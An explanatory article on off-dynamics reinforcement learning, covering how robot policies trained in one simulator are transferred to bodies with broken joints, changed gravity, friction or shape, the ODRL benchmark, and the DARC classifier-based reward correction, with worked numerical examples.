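# Transferring reinforcement-learning policies when joints break, bodies change or forces disturb them

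## Why a policy trained in one simulator fails in another

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Robots mostly learn this way in a physics simulator, because learning takes an enormous number of attempts and simulated falls do no damage. The resulting controller, called the policy, must then work on a real machine, or in a second simulator where gravity is stronger, a limb is shorter or a motor has failed. Policies can lose most of their skill in the move. In one experiment in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* (2024), a policy for a simulated running robot scored 4,897 in the simulator where it had trained, but 653 in a copy with gravity one and a half times as strong, even though the reward had been adjusted during training to allow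 for the change.

Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*. Off-dynamics reinforcement learning means learning a policy that has to perform in a target domain, using a little data from that domain and plentiful data from a source domain with different physics.

### A cheetah with a dead thigh motor

The running robot is the half cheetah, a standard test body. The Farama Foundation's documentation page *Half Cheetah* describes a two-dimensional animal with one back leg and one front leg. Motors turn six joints, at the thigh, shin and foot of each leg. A policy, written π(a|s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s, and in practice it is a neural network. Every 0.05 seconds the policy receives the state, 17 numbers for the body's height, angles and speeds. It then outputs an action, six numbers between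 −1 and 1 that set the torque at each joint.

After each step the cheetah earns a reward equal to its forward speed in metres per second, minus 0.1 times the sum of the squares of the six action numbers. Running at 5 m/s with every motor at full torque earns 5 − 0.6 = 4.4 per step. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or 50 simulated seconds, and its return is the sum of its rewards, here 4,400. The fall in return from 4,897 to 653 therefore means that the cheetah slowed from about five metres a second to about one.

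Learning algorithms usually shrink distant rewards by a discount factor γ, a number just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.99^100, or 37% of its full value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard objective as the expected discounted sum of rewards. The value function V(s) is that expected sum for a policy that starts in state s; it is high for a cheetah in mid-stride and low for one on its back. The Q-function Q(s,a) is the same quantity when the first action is a, such as one hard push of the back thigh at one moment of the stride.

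The result of a push depends on the dynamics, p(s'|s,a), which give the probability of each next state s' given the current state s and action a. A dead motor changes these probabilities. In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) give every joint a health between 0 and 1 and multiply the commanded torque by it. A thigh motor at health 0.6 produces 60% of the commanded torque, and at 0 it produces none. The action a is the command, so the policy can still send the cheetah's dead thigh motor any number from −1 to 1, and only the consequences differ. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) separates power loss, after which a joint swings freely, from locking, after which it barely moves. Experiments on broken joints vary in which kind of damage they imitate.

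Many of these experiments train the policy with soft actor-critic, which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018). One network, the actor, is the policy. Another, the critic, estimates Q, and the actor shifts towards actions with high estimates. At every step, the algorithm adds a bonus to the reward equal to a weight α times the policy's entropy, which measures how random its choice of action is. If two pushes have Q-values of 10 and 9, the best policy under this objective picks the better push 73% of the time with α = 1 and almost always with α = 0.1. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) states that the ordinary objective returns as α goes to zero. The bonus keeps the policy trying several gaits during training. The algorithm can also learn from stored steps that an older policy collected, which is convenient when the data come from two places.

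### Two decision processes that differ in one term

States, actions, dynamics, a reward rule, a distribution of starting states ρ₀ and a discount factor together make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Off-dynamics reinforcement learning involves two of them:

M_source = (S, A, p_source, r, ρ₀, γ)

M_target = (S, A, p_target, r, ρ₀, γ)

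The aim is a policy that maximises the expected discounted return under p_target. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (Hemo, Sefi and colleagues, 2026) still states the problem this way, six years after Eysenbach and colleagues did. The difference between p_source and p_target is the dynamics shift. A shorter leg fits this definition because the cheetah still has 17 state numbers and six torques, but an extra leg would change those counts and so would not fit. The reward rule also stays the same, although a lame cheetah receives less reward because it covers less ground.

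Target data are scarcer in some studies than in others. Data are counted in transitions, each a recorded step with its state, action and next state. Eysenbach and colleagues collected about ten source transitions for each target transition, and Xu, Bai and colleagues (2023) give the same ratio as typical in *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering*. The gravity experiment used a hundred source transitions for each target transition.

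Domains also differ in how a learner can access them. A learner is online in a domain if it can act there, and offline if it has only a fixed set of recordings. An online learner can try a new gait on the cheetah, while an offline learner must judge that gait from recordings of other gaits. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2024) built the *ODRL* benchmark to cover all four combinations of online and offline source and target. Its offline target sets for walking and running robots hold 5,000 transitions, which for the cheetah is five episodes, or a little over four minutes of movement. The researchers kept the sets small because, with much more target data, existing offline algorithms could do without the source. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the most restricted combination, in which both domains are fixed datasets and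 the target dataset is much smaller.

### Measuring the shift

Two measures of the distance between probability distributions recur in this work. Suppose a push leads to either a clean stride or a stumble, and the probability of a clean stride is 90% in the source and 50% in the target. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It always lies between 0 and 1, and here it is 0.4. KL divergence is the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. From source to target it is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

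If the dead motor rules out the clean stride entirely, total variation rises to 0.9. The KL divergence from source to target becomes infinite, because the clean stride is possible in the source but not in the target. The KL divergence from target to source is only ln(1/0.1), about 2.3. A method built on one direction can therefore behave quite differently from a method built on the other. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is never more than the square root of half the KL divergence. Xu and colleagues use this inequality to bound how much return a policy can lose.

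Total variation and KL divergence are awkward for simulators without randomness, where the same state and command always give the same next state. If the source and target outcomes differ by even a millimetre, total variation is 1 and KL divergence is infinite, the same values as for a difference of a metre. Hemo and colleagues point out that the ratio of the two probabilities also goes to zero or infinity in this case. Eysenbach and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that the source dynamics must be random enough, and they suggest adding noise.

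A large difference between environments need not cause a large drop in a policy's return. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) separate the reality gap, which is the difference between the environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference in one policy's return between them. For example, a cheetah that hardly uses its back thigh would lose little return when that motor fails. Transfer should aim for a high return in the target environment. The survey instead sets the smallest performance gap as the objective, which cannot be right if taken literally, because a policy that stands still has almost no gap but is useless.

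### Three ways to lose performance

The plainest cause is that commands no longer have their intended effect. When the cheetah falls behind its stride, a policy trained on a healthy body may command a harder push from the back thigh. If that joint is dead, the body lags further and the policy repeats the command. Zhang and colleagues measured such losses in a simulation of Cassie, a two-legged robot, with twelve controlled joints. With six to eight joints weakened or dead, an ordinary policy averaged a return of 3.94. A policy that estimated each joint's health and adjusted its commands averaged 40.50 on the same damaged bodies, so they were still capable of about ten times the ordinary policy's return. On a simpler planar walker with at most three bad joints, the difference was proportionally much smaller: the ordinary policy scored 633 in the walking task and the adaptive one 776.

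A dragging leg also puts the body into states that never occurred in training. The network still turns any 17 numbers into six torques, but no training experience has shaped its output in those states. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem for programs that copy an expert from recordings. In a state absent from the recordings, the learner has no information about what the expert would do or where any action leads, so its choice is effectively arbitrary.

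A small chance of leaving the familiar states at each step adds up quickly. If the chance is 1%, about 63% of runs have left after 100 steps (1 − 0.99^100), which is five seconds of running for the cheetah. Rajaraman and colleagues use the same reasoning to estimate the damage, assuming that a learner never returns once it has left. At 1% per step, a run of 10 steps then loses half a step on average, a run of 100 loses 37, and a run of 1,000 loses about 900. Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the loss by seventy, which is why their bound grows with the square of the length until the whole run is lost. The assumption overstates the loss when a stumbling robot recovers, but a fixed 1% understates the risk from a dead thigh, which interferes with every stride.

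Small errors can accumulate and gradually throw a run off course, even when it stays among familiar states. Suppose the target differs from the source by a tiny amount e at each step. If the policy's corrections shrink the existing deviation by 5% per step, the total never exceeds 20e. If the motion is unstable and the deviation grows by 5% per step instead, it reaches about 2,600e after 100 steps. Aljalbout and colleagues list a milder form of this problem among the symptoms of the reality gap, in which performance may decline over long tasks as a simulator's small numerical errors accumulate.

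Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a smooth, deterministic imitator can make errors in execution that exceed its training error by a factor exponential in the length of the task, even in systems where disturbances die out on their own. Their imitator trains and runs under the same dynamics, so the theorem does not cover a dynamics shift, but the proof suggests a similar difficulty there. In the proof, the data fit two possible systems, the learner cannot tell which one it faces, and any policy it learns destabilises one of them. A policy trained only in the source simulator has at least as much trouble telling a working thigh joint from a failed one.

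### Why optimisation makes it worse

A change in the physics is more likely to hurt a trained policy than an arbitrary one, because training searches for whatever scores best in the source simulator. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect simulation optimisation bias. Suppose ten gaits would each earn 3,000 in the target, and the simulator independently scores each one 500 too high or 500 too low with equal chance. The simulated scores are right on average, but training keeps the gait with the highest one. The chance that none of the ten is overrated is 1 in 1,024, so the chosen gait almost certainly scores 3,500 in the simulator and 3,000 in the target. Muratore and colleagues prove more generally that, for policies trained on a random sample of simulator settings, the expected bias is never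 negative, even when the errors in those settings average out to zero.

With a dead joint the errors do not average out, because the source keeps rewarding movements that the target does not allow. Eysenbach and colleagues trained a simulated seven-joint arm that was intact in the source and had one joint disabled in the target. Over 100,000 steps of training in the source on the ordinary reward, the arm's movements became steadily less likely under the target's dynamics relative to the source's. The arm was coming to rely on the joint that it would lose, so more practice made the policy less fit for the target. The trend reversed only when they began to penalise movements that were less likely in the target than in the source.

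In another test, the cheetah earned reward for running in either direction. Running backwards is easier to learn, but in the target environment an obstacle stood behind the cheetah. Across this task and three with broken joints, policies trained in the source environment by ordinary methods did considerably worse in the target than policies trained there.

These failures can occur even when the simulator is accurate. The source simulator describes a healthy arm correctly, and using all seven joints is sensible there. A related problem, which persists in recent work, is that policies exploit a simulator's flaws. *LoComposition* (2026) reports that when operating limits were removed from the training of a four-legged robot, the policy made progress over rough ground with motions that exceeded what the hardware could accept. Engineers can add known limits to the source simulator, but a thigh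 motor can fail in the field without warning.

One response is to train the policy on conditions broad enough to cover the change, then deploy it with its weights fixed. Its behaviour can still adjust. For example, the policy of Zhang and colleagues estimates which joints are weak from the last ten steps of commands and responses. The alternative is to adapt the policy itself using recorded target transitions. Hemo and colleagues, for instance, train in simulation with soft actor-critic and then continue on a mixture of simulated and target data. Adaptation can correct for unforeseen changes, but collecting each target transition takes time on the failing machine. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore plot a method's return against the number of target transitions it has used.

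## The test environments: broken joints, altered bodies and pushes

Experiments on dynamics shifts mostly move a policy from one simulator to another rather than to a real machine. The usual simulator is MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes how rigid segments joined by hinges move, including how the ground affects them. A text file lists the robot's segments, joint limits and motors, along with the strength of gravity. To create a target domain, researchers edit this file or change the commands before they reach the motors. Lyu and colleagues, for example, halve gravity for the simulated cheetah, from −9.81 to −4.905. Because the altered robot is also simulated, researchers can train a policy on it directly to see how well that body can move, which would be slow and expensive on a damaged machine.

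### The robots

The test environments use four bodies besides the half cheetah, including the hopper, the walker and the ant. The hopper is a single leg with three motors, and the walker has two legs and six motors. Both move in a vertical plane, as the half cheetah does. The ant moves in three dimensions on four legs, each with a hip motor and an ankle motor. Its state has 111 numbers in the version that Eysenbach and colleagues use.

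The reacher is an arm that has to bring its tip to a goal, but the name refers to two different arms. Eysenbach and colleagues use one with seven joints. The penalty at each step is half the distance to the goal plus a tenth of the sum of the squared commands, and an episode lasts 100 steps. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation*, which introduced the DARAIL method, lists the standard Reacher-v2, a two-joint arm whose returns are not comparable with those of the seven-joint arm.

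The rules for ending an episode also affect the returns. A cheetah episode always lasts 1,000 steps, but a hopper or walker episode ends when the robot falls. A walker that earns 4 per step and falls after 100 steps gets 400 instead of 4,000. The same damage can therefore look much worse on a walker than on a cheetah.

Eysenbach and colleagues treat the rule for ending an episode as part of the dynamics and built a test around it. A simulated humanoid trains in a source domain where every episode lasts 300 steps, even if the humanoid falls. In the target domain, the episode ends when the humanoid falls. The task reward is zero in both domains, so the humanoid can learn to stay upright only from the difference between them.

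### What "broken" means

In the 2020 tests by Eysenbach and colleagues, a broken joint receives zero torque whatever the policy commands. Let a⁰ be the command a with the broken joint's number replaced by zero. Then

p_target(s'|s,a) = p_source(s'|s,a⁰)

The broken joint is the back thigh in the cheetah, the third joint in the seven-joint arm and the fourth motor in the ant. The source robot is intact.

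DARAIL's main tests reverse the direction of transfer, from a broken source to an intact target. In the cheetah and the reacher, the first motor never responds. In the ant and the walker, it fails with probability 0.8 at each step and otherwise works normally. If failures are independent across steps, the motor has only an 11% chance (0.8^10) of failing ten steps in a row, so the fault is intermittent rather than permanent.

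The remaining 20% chance that the source motor works keeps the KL divergence from target to source finite. Suppose a powered push and a failed push never lead to the same next state. The result of a powered push then has probability 1 in the target and 0.2 in the source, a ratio of 5, so the divergence is ln 5, about 1.6. If the source motor were permanently dead, both the ratio and the divergence would be infinite.

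DARAIL first trains a policy in the source with a corrected reward, then uses that policy's runs as examples to imitate. When the ant's or walker's motor was permanently dead, the first policy did poorly even in the source, and its return in the target was close to zero. The researchers therefore set the figure at 0.8, a milder fault that left good runs to imitate, so these tests show how the method performs on damage that its first stage can handle.

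ODRL, the benchmark by Lyu and colleagues, restricts how far a joint can turn but leaves the motors at full strength. The easy, medium and hard levels keep 80%, 50% and 20% of the normal range. The ant's four hips normally swing 30° either way, and the three levels cut this to 24°, 15° and 6°. Its ankles normally bend between 30° and 70°, but only between 30° and 38° at the hard level. On the walker, the foot restriction applies to both feet.

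| Source | Effect of the fault | Joints affected | Damaged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eysenbach and colleagues | No torque, whatever the command | One per robot | Target |
| *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* | No torque, always or with probability 0.8 | One per robot | Source, in the main tests |
| Lyu and colleagues | Full torque, but 80%, 50% or 20% of the normal range | A type of joint, such as all the ant's hips | Target |

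These faults call for different adjustments. A dead motor changes the result of every non-zero command to that joint. A restricted joint behaves normally until it reaches its stop, so an ant whose gait swings the hips by 12° would be unaffected at the medium level but would hit the stop on every stride at the hard level. The labels describe how much of the range is removed, not how hard it is to adapt. Lyu and colleagues found, for example, that almost all methods did well on the ant with its ankles at the hard level.

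### Choosing the most damaging joint

For each robot, Eysenbach and colleagues broke the joint for which a policy trained in the source fell furthest behind one trained in the target. The heavy losses of source-trained policies in these tests therefore represent something close to the worst single failure, and breaking an average joint would do less harm.

The criterion also favours damage that a robot can work around. Suppose the source-trained policy earns 500 and the target-trained policy 4,000 when joint A is broken, and they earn 200 and 1,000 when joint B is broken. Breaking joint B does more harm, but joint A is selected because its gap is larger, 3,500 against 800. Tests chosen this way leave a lot of room for adaptation to help, so they are well suited to showing that a method works but give a poor estimate of how much it would gain after a random fault.

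Chance may add to the effect, because the researchers generally ran three random seeds per experiment and the largest of several noisy gaps tends to be an overestimate. However, they based the choice only on two ordinary training runs, not on their own method's score, so it exaggerates the harm of ignoring the shift more than it favours one adaptive method over another.

### Gravity, friction and body shape in ODRL

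Before 2024, researchers mostly built their own altered robots, which made results hard to compare. ODRL provides a common set of 80 tasks, 20 for each of four robots (cheetah, ant, hopper and walker). Each robot has four friction tasks, four gravity tasks, six tasks with restricted joints and six with altered bodies. The standard robot is always the source, and the altered one is the target.

The gravity tasks multiply gravity by 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5. A robot that leaves the ground at 2 m/s normally rises 20 cm and lands after 0.4 seconds. At a tenth of normal gravity it rises two metres and lands after four seconds, so a policy that relies on landing within a few steps spends most of its time in the air. At five times normal gravity it rises 4 cm, and its motors must support five times the weight with the same strength.

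Friction changes by the same four factors. It limits how hard a foot can push backwards before it slips. A foot that slips at 400 newtons on the normal floor slips at 40 newtons when friction is a tenth as strong. At five times normal friction, it hardly slips, but a foot that the gait normally slides forward catches on the floor.

The altered bodies have longer or shorter segments. The ant's two front legs, or all four, shrink to 80%, 50% or 20% of their normal size. The cheetah gets a shorter thigh or torso, and the walker a shorter leg or a longer torso. The hopper's foot shrinks to 80%, 60% or 40%, while its torso grows to 1.5, 2 or 2.5 times normal. A shorter leg shortens the stride and lowers the body, so the policy receives unfamiliar height readings even when the robot is standing still.

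ODRL also has 18 maze tasks and 24 hand tasks. In the maze tasks, the ant stays the same and the wall layout changes. There are three maze sizes with six layouts each, and the ant earns one point for reaching the goal. In the hand tasks, a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom twirls a pen, opens a door, hammers a nail or moves a ball. One set of tasks limits the joints of the thumb and index finger to a half, a quarter or an eighth of their range. Another shrinks the four fingers to the same fractions of their size and leaves the thumb unchanged. Even the easy level removes as much of the joint range as the medium level does for the walking robots.

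Each ODRL task alters one thing, but Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that real transfers may combine several of these changes. A worn robot on a wet floor, for example, has weak joints and low friction at once.

### Data budgets and scores

The online and offline settings differ in how much target data the learner gets, as well as in whether it can act in the target. When both domains are online, Lyu and colleagues allow a million steps in the source and 100,000 in the target, which is 83 minutes of running for the cheetah. An offline target dataset has 5,000 transitions for the walking robots or the hand, and 10,000 for a maze.

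The quality of the recordings varies too. Target datasets for the walking robots and the hand come from a random policy, an expert, or a "medium" policy whose training stopped at about a third to a half of expert performance. Source recordings for the walking robots come in six grades of quality from D4RL, an older collection of offline datasets. Pairing each of the 80 tasks with each of the six grades gives 480 possible tests with an offline source and an online target.

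Lyu and colleagues collected the hand recordings with DARC, the 2020 method of Eysenbach and colleagues, because soft actor-critic failed to learn the altered hand tasks even after five million steps in the target environment. DARC is also one of the methods that the benchmark compares.

To put different robots on one scale, ODRL converts a policy's return J in the target into a normalised score:

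score = 100 × (J − J_random) / (J_expert − J_random)

In an invented example, a random policy on an altered robot earns −200, an expert earns 5,800 and the learned policy earns 2,800. The learned policy beats random by 3,000 and the expert beats it by 6,000, so the score is 100 × 3,000 / 6,000 = 50. A policy that does worse than random scores below 0, so a return of −320 would score −2, and a policy that beats the expert scores above 100.

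Each task has its own reference returns, so equal scores need not mean equal speed. If more severe damage lowered the expert's return to 1,800, a score of 50 would correspond to a return of only 800. The score measures how much of the achievable performance a policy has recovered on that body. The return is more useful to anyone who needs the robot to cover a certain distance.

Researchers still use ODRL, though not always in full. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, use 32 of the 80 walking tasks, covering gravity and friction changes at all four levels on all four walking robots, with medium-quality recordings. Their main comparison has no restricted joints or altered bodies, so it gives no direct evidence about damage. Other recent studies of damage define their own faults, as Zhang, Wang and Zuo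 do with their joint-health scale.

Experiments by Yang and colleagues also check whether ODRL's target datasets are small enough that the source data is needed. They trained the same offline algorithm on source data, target data or both, for the cheetah and the walker. With the cheetah's friction halved, training on source data alone scored 76, target data alone 45 and both together 70. With friction at five times normal, the scores were 17, 64 and 45.

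Across the tasks, training on the small target set alone beat training on it combined with uncorrected source data in all eight cases where gravity or friction was 0.1 or 5 times normal. At 0.5 and 2 times normal, the combination did better in six of eight cases. A method tested on the most extreme shifts should therefore beat training on the target data alone as well as training on the combination.

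### How a push enters the dynamics

A push is an outside force F that lasts for a time t and changes the velocity of a free body of mass m by Ft/m. The simulator adds this force to those from the motors and the ground when it computes the next state. The next state s' then depends on F as well as on the current state s and action a, so its distribution is p(s'|s,a,F). The policy usually cannot observe F.

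If the force varies independently from step to step, it is simply noise. Averaging over the possible forces gives ordinary dynamics:

p(s'|s,a) = Σ_F P(F) p(s'|s,a,F)

Each push is independent of earlier ones, so the current state still contains everything that helps predict the next state. The source and target can differ in how strong or one-sided the pushes are, which is a dynamics shift like any other.

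Eysenbach and colleagues built a small example in which an archer shoots at a target 70 metres to the north. An arrow released at angle θ lands 70 sin θ + f/cos²θ metres to the side, where f is the effect of the wind. The source environment is outdoors, where f has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The target environment is indoors, where f has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The best outdoor angle is about −0.8°, since 70 sin(−0.8°) is −0.98, which almost cancels the average wind. The best indoor angle is 0°. No policy can cancel an individual gust, because the archer releases the arrow before the gust is known.

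A force that lasts for a whole episode can be harder to handle. If it is the same in every episode, the policy can learn one fixed response, as it can for gravity. Suppose instead that a steady wind blows from the left in half the episodes and from the right in the others, and the state does not include its direction. Each step is equally likely to drift either way when averaged over episodes, but all the steps within one episode drift the same way. The probability of two successive drifts to the left is therefore one half, whereas it would be one quarter if the steps were independent.

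When the observed state leaves out the wind, recent steps help to predict the next one, so the state is not Markov. A policy that uses only the current state must act as if the wind were equally likely to come from either side, but one that remembers the last few steps can infer the direction and lean into it. Adding the wind to the state would also solve the problem, if the robot could measure it. A motor that fails partway through a run creates the same difficulty, which is why the policy of Zhang, Wang and Zuo estimates joint health from the last ten steps.

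Some test environments change the obstacles and leave the body alone. Eysenbach and colleagues put a wall three metres behind the half cheetah. The 17 numbers that usually make up the cheetah's state do not include its position along the track, so the same posture and speed could lead to another stride or to a collision. They added the position to the state so that the policy could distinguish the two cases. *Off-Dynamics Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Hetero-Domain* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) lengthens a wall that the learner has to go around. The longer wall blocks steps between neighbouring positions near the corner, so the learner cannot simply copy the demonstrated path.

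None of ODRL's 80 walking tasks includes a push. The gravity tasks come closest, since gravity is an outside force, but it is constant and always points down. A policy could therefore do well on the whole benchmark without having to recover from a push.

### Pushes compared with broken joints

In a 2018 computer animation experiment, researchers trained simulated humanoids to imitate recordings of human movement, then tested them with direct pushes. They pushed the pelvis for 0.2 seconds halfway through a movement cycle, raising the force in steps of 10 newtons until the humanoid fell. While running, the humanoid withstood up to 720 newtons from behind and 300 from the side. While walking, it withstood up to 240 newtons from behind and 300 from the side.

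The humanoid weighed 45 kg, so 720 newtons was about 1.6 times its weight. Such a push would add 3.2 m/s to the speed of a free body of that mass. The policy had not been trained with pushes, and the researchers suspected that it had learned to recover because its actions varied randomly during training. The humanoid's joint controllers probably helped too. The policy chose target angles for the joints 30 times a second, and a feedback controller at each joint supplied the torque to reach them, resisting pushes even between the policy's decisions. The cheetah's policy sets torques directly, without such controllers.

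A short push tests whether a robot can recover a gait that still works. All its motors are intact, and once the force stops, the dynamics are the same as in training. If the gait shrinks any deviation by 5% per step, less than 5% of the deviation is left after 60 steps. A dead motor disturbs every stride, so the deviation never dies away, and the old gait may no longer be possible. The robot then needs a different way of moving, and the test measures how much total reward it can regain.

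The 2018 experiments also tested a change of body. The researchers transferred the humanoid's running policy, without retraining, to a model of Atlas, a humanoid robot with almost four times the mass. The policy scored 0.013, where 1 is the highest possible return. A policy trained on the Atlas model from the same recording scored 0.846, so the body was capable of the movement. Atlas differs from the first humanoid far more than a robot with one dead motor differs from an intact one, so this result does not show how much a broken joint would lower the score. But the transferred policy had withstood pushes of 720 newtons and still could not run at all in the new body, so a good result in a push test is weak evidence that a policy will cope with a lasting change to the robot.

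## Correcting the reward with classifiers

A policy trained with the ordinary reward can learn to rely on a joint that will fail in the target domain. With reward correction, the policy still trains in the source domain, but it loses reward for every step that would be unlikely in the target. Eysenbach and colleagues based their 2020 method, Domain Adaptation with Rewards from Classifiers (DARC), on this idea.

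DARC is appealing because it needs little target data. It only has to classify each recorded step as coming from the source or the target. A network can learn this from fewer examples than it would need to simulate the target ant, which requires predicting all 111 numbers of the next state. A robot that learns only in the target also needs more data, because it has to find by trial which of its many possible movements earn reward. DARC's target recordings need not include rewards, and the policy learns everything else from practice in the source. If the two domains are identical, the correction is zero and training proceeds as usual.

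### Where the correction comes from

The derivation treats rewards as a statement of how often each trajectory ought to occur. In the target domain, the desired probability of a trajectory τ is

p(τ) ∝ ρ₀(s₁) × Π p_target(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) × exp(Σ r(s_t,a_t))

where Π multiplies and Σ adds over the steps of the episode. The middle factor measures how plausible the movement is under the target's physics, and the last one measures how well it pays. If two runs are equally plausible and earn returns of 10 and 9, the better one should occur e times as often, or about 2.7 times. A run in which a dead thigh motor drives the leg has probability zero, however much it would earn.

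The policy practises in the source, so its own trajectories have the probability

q(τ) = ρ₀(s₁) × Π p_source(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) π(a_t|s_t)

The learner controls only π. DARC chooses it to bring q as close as possible to p, as measured by the KL divergence from q to p, which is the average of log q − log p over the policy's own source trajectories. The starting probabilities cancel, leaving

KL(q‖p) = E_q[Σ (log π + log p_source − log p_target − r)] + constant

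The constant comes from scaling p so that its probabilities sum to one, and it does not depend on the policy. Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as maximising

E_q[Σ (r − log π + Δr)], with Δr = log p_target(s'|s,a) − log p_source(s'|s,a)

The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so the first two terms are the objective of soft actor-critic with the entropy weight α set to 1, and only Δr is new. Δr is zero for a step that is equally likely in both domains. If a step has probability 90% in the source and 9% in the target, Δr lowers the reward by ln 10, or about 2.3. It raises the reward for steps that are more likely in the target.

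This direction of the KL divergence is called the reverse KL. It averages over source trajectories, which the learner has in abundance, whereas the forward KL would need examples of ideal behaviour in the target. It also lets the policy settle on a single good gait, because trajectories that the policy never produces do not enter the average. For the same reason, the correction can discourage movements that the source robot makes but cannot teach movements it is unable to make, so transfer is much harder when the source robot is the broken one.

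Eysenbach and colleagues show that the corrected objective can also be read as maximising the ordinary reward, but only among policies whose steps look similar enough under both sets of dynamics. They prove that the resulting policy is close to optimal in the target if the best target policy also does well in the source.

### Why it takes two classifiers

Computing Δr directly would require the probabilities p_target and p_source, which the learner does not know. Bayes' rule gets round this. Suppose a classifier looks at a state, an action and the next state, and estimates the probability that the step came from the target. Its odds are

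p(target|s,a,s') / p(source|s,a,s') = [p_target(s'|s,a) / p_source(s'|s,a)] × [p(target|s,a) / p(source|s,a)]

The first bracket is the ratio that DARC needs. The second gives the odds that a classifier would assign from the state and action alone. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

Δr = log [p(target|s,a,s') / p(source|s,a,s')] − log [p(target|s,a) / p(source|s,a)]

The classifier without s' is needed because the two datasets differ in the situations they contain as well as in their physics. Suppose that, in equal samples from both domains, a hard push in mid-stride occurs four times as often in the source data as in the target data. Even if the push has the same effect in both domains, a classifier given the whole step puts the odds of the target at 1 to 4. Used on its own, it would lower the policy's reward by ln 4, about 1.4 points, for a movement that transfers perfectly. The classifier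 without s' also gives odds of 1 to 4, so the difference between their log-odds is zero.

Suppose that this push leads to a clean stride 90% of the time in the source and 50% of the time in the target. After a clean stride, the odds for the target fall from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.5/0.9, or 0.14. The log odds are −1.97 with the next state and −1.39 without it. Their difference, −0.59, equals ln(0.5/0.9).

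In *Maintaining the illusion of reality*, a blog post about the method, Eysenbach (2020) writes that the aim is for the next state to give no extra information about which domain the robot is in. Accordingly, the classifier for the whole step adds its own output to that of the classifier for state and action, so Δr is the part that the next state contributes.

### The training loop

DARC keeps two stores of transitions, one for each domain, and repeats these steps:

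1. The current policy acts in the source, and the learner stores the transition.
2. After every tenth source step, the same policy takes one step in the target, and the learner stores that transition separately.
3. The learner draws a batch from each store and trains both classifiers to tell the domains apart.
4. It computes Δr for the source transitions and adds it to their rewards.
5. Soft actor-critic updates the policy on these source transitions.

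The target transitions train only the classifiers, not the policy. They are collected by running the current policy, so the classifiers keep receiving examples of its latest movements. The drawback is that a partly trained policy has to run on the damaged machine throughout training.

Eysenbach and colleagues found training slightly more stable when they left out the correction at first, usually for 100,000 steps. They also added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the classifiers' inputs. The noise makes it harder for the classifiers to memorise individual target transitions, which is a risk when there are so few.

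### A joint that should stay idle

A one-joint example shows how the correction changes behaviour. In the source, a command a changes the joint's velocity by ka plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. In the target the motor is dead, so only the noise remains. If the velocity changes by d, the two Gaussian densities give

Δr = [(d − ka)² − d²] / (2σ²)

In the source, d is ka on average, and the expected correction is

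E[Δr] = −(ka)² / (2σ²)

With k = 1 and σ = 0.5, a full push (a = 1) lowers the reward by 2 points on average. If the noise cancels the push and the joint does not move, the reward rises by 2 points, because a dead joint would have done the same. Leaving the joint idle (a = 0) does not change the reward. Neither do commands to healthy joints, since they have the same effect in both domains, so the policy can rely on those joints instead.

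How hard the policy pushes depends on the reward for pushing. Suppose the push earns one extra point per unit of command in the source. The policy then maximises a − a²/(2σ²), and the best command is σ², up to the limit of 1. At σ = 0.5 the policy pushes at a quarter of full strength, and at σ = 0.1 it leaves the joint almost idle. At σ = 1 it still pushes at full strength, because a full push earns one point and the correction subtracts only half a point. The noise then hides so much of the difference between the domains that the correction is too weak to reduce the push.

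As the noise σ approaches zero, the penalty for even the slightest command grows without limit. For a full push, it is 50 points at σ = 0.1 and 5,000 at σ = 0.01, while a cheetah running well earns about five points per step. At very small σ, the policy would lose almost as much reward from a harmless twitch as from a gait that depends on the dead joint.

This is one reason why Eysenbach and colleagues want randomness in the source. Their proof requires the target's outcomes to be possible in the source, and adding noise or combining several source simulators makes more of them possible. In the joint example, though, adding noise only to the source would not keep the penalty finite. If the target's noise has a standard deviation τ different from the source's, the command-dependent part of the penalty is (ka)²/(2τ²), which still grows without bound as τ approaches zero.

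Noise on the classifiers' inputs helps more, because it blurs both domains. If it has standard deviation ν and affects only the next state, the expected penalty becomes (ka)²/(2(σ² + ν²)). With ν = 1, the penalty for a full push never exceeds half a point, even in an exact simulator. MuJoCo adds no randomness, so the true Δr would have been minus infinity for many steps with the broken robots. Training was possible because the input noise and the networks' limited precision kept the corrections finite. On the broken arm, DARC did poorly with little or no noise and also with too much.

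*Learn A Flexible Exploration Model for Parameterized Action Markov Decision Processes* (2025) instead uses the Wasserstein distance to measure the mismatch between a real environment and a learned model of it. This distance depends on how far apart the predicted states are, so it stays informative when the two predictions do not overlap.

### An archer who cannot avoid the wind

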